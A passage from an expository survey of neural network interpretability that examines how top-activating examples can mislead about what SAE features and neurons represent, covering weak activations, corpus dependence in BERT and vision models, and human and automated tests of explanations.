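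Few concepts are this easy to test. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features partly because they were easy to analyse, and that they could not write a simple rule for something like text about fantasy games. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) counts the tokens in each part of the activation range, a cruder method that needs no model of the concept. For one feature, most of the activating tokens were apostrophes, especially at higher activations. This method only works for features that fire on a handful of different tokens, and it can't test a description that depends on context. The apostrophe feature doesn't fire on every apostrophe, but its token count would look much the same as those of two other features that respond to apostrophes in different settings, such as in "we'll" and "don't".

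### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known dispute about weak activations concerns a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the model. One of these features activates most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

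To measure relevance at each activation level, *Scaling Monosemanticity* sampled about 1,000 activations of one feature and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each from 0 to 3. A rating of 3 meant that the feature's description cleanly identified the highlighted text, and 0 meant that it was completely irrelevant to the whole passage. Strong activations almost always matched the description well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The same happened with the three other features tested this way. A feature for transport infrastructure, for example, fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for certain mechanical parts.

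*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post by someone who had also worked on SAEs, raises the concern that naming features after their top examples gives a false sense of security. At the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude 3 Opus rated the text irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations.

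The objection is compatible with what Templeton and colleagues measured, because their claim is about strong activations and the post's is about the typical one. The two disagree about which of these a feature's name should describe, and the answer depends on what the name is for. Someone steering a model can hold a feature at a very high value, so what it does at low levels doesn't matter. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Someone monitoring a model has to react to whatever activations occur. In the post's example, shutting a system down whenever a feature for errors in code fired would cause many false alarms from weak activations, while a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

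The post also criticises sampling from evenly spaced intervals, which was meant to correct for reading only the top activations. Templeton and colleagues' feature pages show examples from such intervals, but not the share of firings each interval represents. The author suggests printing that share next to each interval, which would take little work and fix most of the problem.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the loss of relevance. The activation might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or it might be highest for central examples and lower for related ideas. The SAE might have failed to separate features that the model keeps apart, other features might interfere, or the description might be slightly wrong. If activation is highest for central examples, the feature could still have one coherent meaning, such as "San Francisco landmarks, above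 all the bridge". But then weak activations should mostly be loosely related to the bridge, and a median rating of "irrelevant" doesn't fit that well. The confidence explanation fits somewhat better, since low-confidence guesses are usually wrong.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested whether text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates the feature. On the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. That is a good sign that the model uses the feature for the bridge, but it doesn't show what else activates the feature.

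### Do weak activations matter?

A reply under the forum post defends weighting activations by strength. The commenter agrees that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum activations alone, but says that removing small activations raises the model's loss less than removing large ones. By this argument, a fairer measure of how well a name fits a feature would be the share of total activation the name accounts for, rather than the share of firings.

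The two measures can differ widely. If references to the bridge made up 10% of the feature's activations but averaged more than nine times the strength of the rest, they would supply more than half of the total. A third measure uses squared activations. This is roughly how an SAE's reconstruction error treats them, because removing an activation $f$ along a direction of length one increases the squared error by about $f^2$. The table gives concept B's share in the invented neuron under each measure. The last row is calculated as if every firing had its concept's mean activation.

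| Share held by concept B | B's mean is 3 | B's mean is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firings | 90% | 90% |
| Total activation | 79% | 28% |
| Total squared activation | 62% | 2% |

B dominates by any measure when its mean is 3. When its mean is 0.3, whether B dominates depends on the measure, so we need to know how much weak activations affect the model.

Bricken and colleagues make a strong case for the usual argument that larger activations have larger effects, but only in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the scores of the possible next tokens is linear apart from a rescaling step. For deeper models, they say the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments rather than a watertight proof. Even where the claim holds, it doesn't settle how large the combined effect of many weak activations is.

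Ablation, which means setting a feature to zero and running the rest of the model, gives some direct evidence about weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature in two groups of texts, one with activations near the top of the range and one with activations about half as strong. In both groups, this made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and the effect was larger where the feature was more active. The feature lowered the probability only of punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. So activations at half strength have the same kind of effect as the strongest ones. The experiment did not cover the barely active range, where three quarters of the tokens are not Arabic.

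Templeton and colleagues report that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error. This is the best evidence that weak activations are dispensable, but it isn't very strong because the error is squared. Dropping an activation of 0.3 adds only about 0.09 to the error, while dropping one of 7 adds about 49, so weak activations would look unimportant on this measure almost regardless of whether later layers used them. A better test would remove only a feature's weak activations, then only strong activations with the same total, and compare the changes in the model's prediction loss.

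The reply also gives a reason to worry about weak activations. Suppose a feature is a mixture of the Golden Gate Bridge and positive sentiment. Someone who has read its top examples understands it when the bridge is present, but not when mild positive sentiment activates it weakly. Other parts of the network may use those weak activations. Several features could even represent something, such as deception, by all being weakly active at once, and none of their top examples would show it.

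As counter-evidence, the reply cites Templeton and colleagues' experiment with the code-error feature. They gave the model code that contained a bug and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, and the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. That suggests that this one feature carried much of the model's knowledge of the error. But such a negative value pushes the model hard in the opposite direction instead of just removing the feature, and this could also mask weak signals from other features.

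SoLU, a change Elhage and colleagues introduced to the network, made strong activations cleaner but apparently hid other features among the weak ones. Bricken and colleagues likewise acknowledge that some polysemanticity may be hidden in the low activations of their SAE features.

As a workaround, the forum post proposes ignoring any activation below about half of a feature's maximum when interpreting it. This is reasonable as long as one remembers that the interpretation then applies to the feature with a threshold, and that the original feature may still be polysemantic. If A and B occupied completely separate ranges, the threshold would even turn a polysemantic neuron into a good detector for A. In the invented neuron, however, half of the maximum is 5, and some of B's activations may lie above that, between 5 and 6. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) have a score for how distinctly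 a neuron's activations vary between concepts.

### When the meaning changes with strength

Recent examples show that weak activations can differ from strong ones in more than one way. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. One SAE feature activated most strongly on phrases about nuclear weapons and atomic bombs. At lower activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, it fired on "troops", "threat", "attack" and "operation", and seemed to be about international conflict in general.

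A second feature activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle. At lower activations, it fired on other spacecraft, such as a probe passing Venus, but also on "Star Trek" and on the word "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues also count "like something from the uss enterprise" as unrelated to space because the USS Enterprise is an aircraft carrier, but the phrase could just as well refer to the starship in Star Trek.

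The first premise fails for both features, but in different ways. Nuclear weapons are part of international conflict, so one broader concept covers the first feature's whole range, and the top examples only made it look narrower than it is. No such concept covers spacecraft and "shuttled", which are connected only by the word "shuttle". To call the second feature monosemantic, a reader would have to dismiss some of its weak activations as noise. This SAE's design might produce such noise, because it forces exactly 8 of its 6,144 features to be active on every token, even when fewer than 8 fit.

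Kerrigan and colleagues say that this pattern is common, but they illustrate it with just two features and a few snippets at each activation level. They don't test whether low activations matter, and cite earlier work for the view that these are noisier and less important. Their tool depends on low activations, however, because it ranks features by how often the classifier is wrong on texts where any token activates the feature at all. The error rate for the "nuclear weapons" feature is therefore calculated partly on articles about troops and political threats. They acknowledge that giving strong activations more weight might improve the rankings.

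Not every feature changes in this way. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the classifier gave a high probability to the sports category at every activation level. This is only a correlation, and the categories are very broad, but a feature that responded to unrelated subjects at low levels would probably not show this pattern.

If the meaning changes with strength, the reader's conclusion depends on where the top examples end. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that when strong activations are rare, the images above a cutoff tend to be only just above it. For instance, if the number of images halves with each extra unit of activation, half of the images above any cutoff lie within one unit of it. Moving the cutoff slightly can therefore change many of the examples. In their toy simulation with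 a hard cutoff, slightly raising the target activation shifted about 3.5% of the probability to different inputs.

Their alternative, which shifted about 1.9%, has no cutoff. It multiplies the natural probability of each image by $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ controls how strongly to favour high values. The transition is smoother, but someone still has to choose $\beta$. If every firing of the invented neuron had its concept's mean activation, A and B would have equal weight at $\beta = \ln 9 / 4 \approx 0.55$. At 0.25, B would make up 77% of the sample, and at 1, A would make up 86%.

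Zhou and colleagues used this weighting to generate images for features of the vision model DINOv3. They tuned the strength to make the generated images activate each feature about as much as the top four images in a standard dataset, so the generated images still show the feature at its strongest.

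## How the choice of corpus changes the apparent concept

Sampling a neuron's whole activation range can't reveal activating inputs that the corpus lacks. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of whether the corpus represents the inputs that matter. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and researchers often use it to turn a sentence into a vector.

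### One neuron, three readings

The Quora questions that most activated BERT's neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which might lead a reader to conclude that the neuron responds to song titles or to questions with that grammatical form. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date followed by an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from online novels described somebody pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

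Vijayakumar's (2023) survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, takes such results to mean that the same neurons encode different information depending on the dataset. That wording is misleading, because the network was the same in all three cases, so neuron 221 computed the same function. Each corpus showed a different part of that function.

A single broad concept might still cover all three readings, since all nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for neuron 221 contain the name of a person, band or organisation. But names are common in text, so this would explain at most a small part of why these sentences activated the neuron most strongly.

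### The annotation experiment

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia texts and 198,085 sentences from novels. They ran all 624,712 texts through BERT and, for each one, kept the vector of 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a marker token representing the whole input. A "neuron" in this study is one of those 768 numbers.

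They also took random directions, meaning random weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, and ranked sentences by their dot product with each direction. Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences, all from one corpus. A set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

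| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If each neuron had one meaning that appeared in every corpus, the average would be close to 1. However, some of the extra patterns may have come from a single corpus, since an annotator could report several patterns for the same ten sentences.

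The standard for a pattern was also much lower than in the SoLU experiment, where a theme had to explain at least 80% of the strongest firings. Patterns covered an average of 6.8 of a neuron's top ten sentences, so many of these neurons would have failed the SoLU test even in a single corpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say they annotated 25 randomly selected neurons, but their counts for the four corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25. They therefore probably annotated 25 sets of sentences from a smaller number of neurons, perhaps only six or seven if most neurons appeared in every corpus. The finding that patterns often change with the corpus is fairly convincing, but with so small a sample, the average of 2.5 is a rough estimate.

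### What the random directions imply

Random directions produced coherent top ten sentences as often as neurons did. A shared theme in a unit's top ten is therefore almost no evidence that the unit is a neuron rather than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. It also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to represent that theme, because no one thinks BERT uses every random direction to represent something.

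The comparison is too small to rule out a moderate difference. With 25 and 33 sets, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points, so the true gap could be as much as 15 or 20 points in favor of neurons.

A more important limitation is that these "neurons" are entries of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs, not outputs of an MLP layer's nonlinear function. There was little reason to expect single entries of that vector to mean more than random directions, so the result might not hold for MLP neurons. It would be easy to run the same control on them, and also the related control of repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network.

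### Why a meaningless direction gives a coherent top ten

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the sentences clustered by corpus, and a linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from.

The apparent concept can also change with the corpus because sentences that lie close together in a network's activation space tend to be alike. Suppose that sentences about maths lie around the point (5, 0), sentences about war around (0, 5) and questions about songs around (−4, −4). The direction (−1, 0) then gives the songs a score of about 4, war 0 and maths −5, so its ten highest-scoring sentences are all about songs. Some cluster will score highest on any other direction as well, so its top ten will usually look coherent. If we switch to a corpus without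 songs, the top ten for (−1, 0) will all be about war. Nothing in the network represents "songs or war", and the direction has no special connection to either topic.

In this example, the top score falls from 4 to 0 when the corpus changes. Something similar may happen in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations between pairs of corpora and found that their ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one corpus were stronger than all ten from the other. A second theme found in a second corpus may therefore come from lower in the neuron's activation range, which would make it partly the same problem as with weak activations.

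To test whether closeness explains the patterns, they compared two sets of dot products. One was between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus, the other between the top sentences themselves. If the top ten are just a neighbourhood, the two should have similar distributions. They turned each into a histogram. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the heights of the two histograms in interval $i$, the score is

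$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

which is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The average was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. That seems too strong, because both numbers are close to zero. The value of $L$ depends on how finely one divides the histograms, so a low value may not mean much, but the test only shows that closeness contributes.

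Outliers are a possible alternative explanation. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a word in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Several neurons could seem to share a meaning because the same few unusual sentences activate them all. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% of sentences, or even 10%.

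The remaining cause is annotator error. The six annotators' rates ranged from 23 patterns in 40 directions to 40 patterns in 25, and they disagreed about 38% of the random sets. In about a third of individual verdicts on random sets (19 of 58), the annotator found a pattern. This is worrying because most verdicts on neurons come from a single reader, although controlled tests of readers are better evidence of how often they go wrong.

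### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as maths:

- **Global:** there is a direction along which sentences about maths become more common, wherever in the space one starts.
- **Dataset-level:** there is such a direction, but it works only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local:** sentences about maths cluster together, but they don't become steadily more common in any direction.

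Describing a neuron without naming the corpus would be justified only if the neuron represented a global concept. If it represented a dataset-level direction, "responds to maths" would be true in one corpus and false in another. If it represented a local concept, the label would describe a cluster that happened to lie at the edge of the corpus.

The search for global and dataset-level concepts was based on counts of 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, the sentences were sorted by activation into five equal groups, and each token was checked for whether it became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Two of the 5! (120) possible orderings are steadily increasing or decreasing, so a token would pass this test by chance 1.7% of the time.

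In any single corpus, a trend appeared for between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs. A trend appeared in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, and it ran in the same direction each time for 1.6%. If trends in different corpora were unrelated, we would expect the last figure to be about 0.06%, so global directions do seem to exist. But only about one in seventeen of the trends in the novels held in all four corpora. The tokens with the most trends were the quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", rather than words about subjects like music or war, perhaps partly because a word had to be common in every corpus to be counted.

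Top-activating examples are poorly suited to finding these global directions. Suppose a direction combines ten global concepts and each sentence in the corpus expresses one of them. The top ten examples might then contain one sentence for each concept, and the reader would see no pattern. So the top ten can hide a real global concept as well as suggest one that isn't there.

### Pool tables and horses

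A similar problem occurs in vision models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled each neuron in a scene-classifying network with the concept whose image regions best matched the regions where the neuron was highly active. They did this with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both, 60 received very different ones according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

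A formula assigns these labels, so annotators' imagination can't explain the difference. But some of the disagreements are milder than they look. Neuron 435 was labeled "runway" in one set and "airplane" in the other, and a single concept could easily explain both.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the possibility that the neurons are polysemantic and both labels are correct, because only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the method's threshold of 0.04 for both labels. But the score is a weak test for rare concepts, because it is the area where the concept and the activation overlap, divided by the area that either covers. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of the area of the images and horses cover 0.01%, its score for "horse" can't exceed 0.02, even if it fires on every horse. Concepts differ greatly in frequency between the two sets. Dogs, for example, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and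 0.5% in ADE20k. Many of the 69 neurons could therefore respond to both concepts, with each image set revealing only one.

### Replies

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* gives the most direct reply. It studies next-token neurons, whose output weights closely match the vector for one particular token. A neuron that promotes the word "only" is likely to do so in any kind of text, so its behaviour may be more stable than that of the units in BERT. The paper also draws its prompts from the Pile, which combines sources such as code, books and academic writing. None of 50 sets of top prompts came from a single source, and the typical set drew on four or five.

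This is a good reason to expect less of an illusion, but the paper didn't compare neurons' top prompts source by source to check. Some of the Pile's sources are also very similar, such as biomedical papers and their abstracts. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

Another reply is that part of the problem lies in how people check descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that highly activating inputs alone cannot distinguish the right concept from one that is too broad. Testing whether other Quora questions about songs also activate neuron 221 might have ruled out the "song titles" reading without a second corpus. But a description that passes this test in one corpus can still fail it in another.

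For the same reason, resampling doesn't solve the problem. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how stable a neuron's label is by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and labelling the neuron on each. This shows whether the label depends on a few images that happened to be in the dataset. But a resampled set of Quora questions still contains only Quora questions, and neuron 221 might well be labelled "song titles" almost every time.

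The evidence is more encouraging when researchers start with a concept and look for neurons. *NeST* (2026) identifies neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. When *NeST* replaced one dataset of harmful prompts with another, the two sets of neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of 90.2%, meaning that about nine tenths of the neurons in the combined sets appeared in both. This is an easier test, because both datasets contain the same kind of prompt and the benign prompts stayed the same. It shows that the neurons respond to harmful prompts in both datasets, but not what else they respond to.

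Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis on other models, on individual tokens and on earlier layers. They had looked informally at layers 2 and 7, and the illusion seemed to occur there too. There appears to be no direct replication on a recent large language model, so it is unclear how often the illusion affects the MLP neurons or SAE features of current models.

### Reading several corpora

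Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *N2G* (2023), which also interprets neurons from their top examples, repeats the advice and acknowledges that the dataset limits which concepts one can find. *NeuronScope* (2026) partly follows it. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, it combines strongly activating texts from a million chatbot conversations and from a large web corpus before explaining each neuron.

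If all of a neuron's top ten activations in one corpus are stronger than those in another, as was true for 62% of the comparisons in BERT, the top ten for the merged corpora contains only examples from the first corpus. It is better to list each corpus's top examples separately, with their activations, so that readers can tell whether a new theme activates the neuron as strongly as the old one or comes from the bottom of the range.

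Even several corpora may not include the inputs that activate a neuron. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and found that, on average, 15% of the features in SAEs with 131 thousand features never activated. These features have no top examples in that corpus. *Fluent dreaming for language models* avoids this limit by optimising prompts to activate the neuron. One neuron it describes responds to "for example", but also to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", which a carefully cleaned English corpus might not contain.

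Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a corpus that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the last layer of their network to imitate its original predictions on each set of images. The retrained version matched 75.7% of predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data. Their advice is sensible for finding out what the network learned, but less so for predicting its behaviour in one particular use.

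If a neuron seems to represent the same concept in every corpus tested, that is only provisional evidence that it is monosemantic, because the next corpus could reveal another meaning. Finding two unrelated themes that activate the neuron equally strongly, however, is enough to show that it is polysemantic.

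## How reliable the reader is

Even a well-chosen set of examples can mislead if the reader sees patterns that aren't there. The annotators in the BERT study reported a pattern in about a third of their verdicts on random sentences, and they had no way to find out that they were wrong, because a free description of a neuron has no right answer. Several research groups therefore ask for a prediction instead. The reader looks at some examples and then says how the neuron responds to new inputs whose activations the researchers already know.

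Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with it than without it. The explanation can be a set of examples. The comparison is needed because people may beat chance without help, for instance if strongly activating images tend to be more striking.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on the intermediate layers of a vision network. They used InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, and treated each channel, averaged over the image, as one unit. On each trial, a participant saw the nine reference images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least. The participant had to pick which of two new photographs, one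 from each end of the unit's activation range, activated the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Ten people who already knew this kind of network did 45 trials in each of three conditions. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images from feature visualisation. With no references they were close to chance, so the photographs raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points. In a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them non-experts, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images, and the non-experts did about as well as the experts. Accuracy fell to 73% when participants saw only one top-activating photograph and no weakly activating ones.

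So people do extract information from top-activating examples, which the BERT study could not establish. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants picked the right image and could not tell why they had. A reader can evidently recognise what activates a unit even when there is no obvious name for it.

However, a participant can also succeed by recognising the *weakest* images. The activations were measured before the ReLU, so the weakest images have the most negative sums, and they may have a theme of their own. If all nine are snowy landscapes, a participant can reject a snowy photograph without knowing what activates the unit. Three participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The ReLU turns all negative sums into zero, so a theme among these images doesn't show what makes the unit fire.

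### When the test images are less extreme

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, so they took the new photographs from the extremes too. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale and then made it harder. They recruited over 1,900 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and tested 767 units in nine vision models. Of the 133,310 trials they collected, 76,000 passed their checks for attention and repeat participation.

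With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every model. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and two had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million, but none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest.

For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same reference images but chose the new photographs from those that activated the unit less strongly, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of its activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people had found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in this one.

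They describe the first of these steps as small, but it is large in terms of rank. The original test photographs came from roughly the top 200 of about a million images, whereas an image at the 99th percentile ranks below some 10,000 others. This makes the drop hard to interpret. ImageNet, the dataset they used, has a thousand categories of roughly equal size, so if a unit responded to exactly one category, only about 0.1% of images would contain its concept. Images at the 99th percentile would not contain it, and even a reader who understood the unit perfectly would have to guess.

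Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder test by arguing that a unit's activations form a single smooth hump with a tapering tail, so images at the 99th percentile should belong to the same kind of behaviour as those at the top. But they checked this on 15 units of InceptionV1 and ran the harder test on two other models. A single smooth hump can also come from a mixture of concepts, if a rare one activates the unit strongly and a common one activates it weakly. The result is good evidence that people who have seen the top images cannot predict the rest of the range, but it doesn't show that they misinterpret the top images.

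### A machine in place of the participants

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units with people would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test, and the three published a fuller version as *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their machine interpretability score uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how alike two images are. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a new image $q$ and the images in $E$, the probability of a correct choice is

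$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $q^+$ is the new image that activates the unit strongly, $q^-$ is the one that activates it weakly, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\alpha$, fitted to human results for 5% of the units, sets how confident the choices are. The score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

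Across the units that people had already judged, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Each unit's human accuracy was measured from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect predictor would reach about 0.82. In a more demanding check, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two models, then had 236 people do the original task. People found the units easy or hard as predicted. This is strong evidence that the score can stand in for people on this task, with this kind of test image.

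They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have slightly less interpretable units. Even an untrained network scored above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, which people can use to match images. A correct choice therefore shows that a unit sorts images in a way people can follow, but units with random weights can do that too.

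In an exploratory test, they also found no systematic difference in score between a vision model's original layer and two SAEs trained on it. Perhaps SAEs help less in vision than in language. But the standard version of the score uses only the most extreme activations, where polysemantic neurons often appear monosemantic, so it might miss an improvement at less extreme activations.

### Finding the intruder

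The equivalent test for text comes from research on topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as a set of topics, each a list of words with probabilities. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) argued that the usual assumption that these topics are meaningful needed measuring, and introduced a task called word intrusion. As Mayhew (2013) describes it in lecture slides on the paper, one takes the five most probable words of a topic, adds a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffles the six and asks a person to find the one that doesn't belong. In "violin, cello, mortgage, flute, piano, drum", it is easy to pick out "mortgage". If the topic is incoherent, people can only guess, and will be right about one time in six. The paper found that models which predicted unseen documents better sometimes had less meaningful topics, so the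 standard measure of a model's quality was a poor guide to its interpretability.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, even if the person can't put the difference into words. A reader sees five 32-token snippets. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Markers surround the tokens that activated the feature, or randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. A reader guessing at random would pick the intruder 20% of the time.

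All four activating snippets come from the same decile, or tenth, of the feature's activations ranked by strength. The test covers all ten deciles in turn, so unlike the standard forced-choice test, it includes weak activations.

For 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but stayed well above chance, and it remained above 75% for the most interpretable features. Weak activations look more interpretable here than in the ratings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but the tests differ. A snippet can be irrelevant to a feature's name and still resemble three other snippets that activate the feature equally weakly.

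The human readers were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know what SAE features tend to look like. A reader could also sometimes spot the intruder from the layout of the markers alone, because features often fire on several adjacent tokens, while random markers will usually be scattered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its accuracy on each feature correlated at 0.85 with that of the human readers. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human readers correlated with each other at 0.87. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 27% accuracy, so the reader has to be fairly capable. People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign, because it suggests that the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Stronger models might rely on such patterns.

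Agreement between readers is easier to measure than accuracy, and much current work measures only agreement. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o read the top-activating contexts of 100 features and score each on a rubric, then compares its annotations with those of people. Readers who see the same top examples can agree because they make the same mistake. The intruder task can measure accuracy because its correct answer doesn't depend on the readers.

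Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. In this version all five snippets activate the feature, but one, the intruder, comes from a different activation decile. If a feature only detected whether one concept was present, snippets from different deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near chance, 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four snippets came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features are not both monosemantic and binary (either on or off).

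That leaves open whether the features are polysemantic or respond to one concept in degrees. Paulo and Belrose expected that, if a concept came in degrees, a strong snippet among weak ones would be as easy to find as a weak one among strong ones. But the model found the strong snippet only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may not be evidence against degrees, because four weak snippets may share no clear theme, and the strong one, as the clearest instance of the concept, may look the least out of place.

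### Crowdsourcing beyond the top

Forced choice and intruder detection both test examples. To test a written description, researchers have often shown online workers a neuron's top images and asked whether the description fits. The resulting score is the share of top images that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this score can't reveal when a description is too broad.

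Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave the workers a simpler job. They see a concept and 15 images, and mark the images that contain it. They know nothing about the neuron's activations, so they can't talk themselves into a pattern. The score is the correlation between the neuron's activation $a_i$ on each image and the concept's presence $c_i$, over all the images in the dataset:

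$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

where the bars mean that one has subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation. Having three workers label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Labelling a small random sample doesn't work either, because most concepts are rare and the sample might not contain a single instance.

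Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They choose images with probability roughly proportional to $|\bar a_i\, \bar c_i|$, using a rough estimate of $c_i$ from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. This favors images that activate the neuron strongly *and* seem to show the concept, but gives every image some chance of selection. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each image by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under theirs. With a thirtieth of the labels, this method was about as accurate as uniform sampling.

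Workers also make mistakes. On five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, they were wrong about 13% of the time, and they may do worse on subtler ones. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a 13% error rate gives about 44 correct detections and 6,500 false ones. The remedy is to combine the votes by Bayes' rule. If one assumes beforehand that 1% of images show the concept, and two workers both say that an image does, the probability that they are right is

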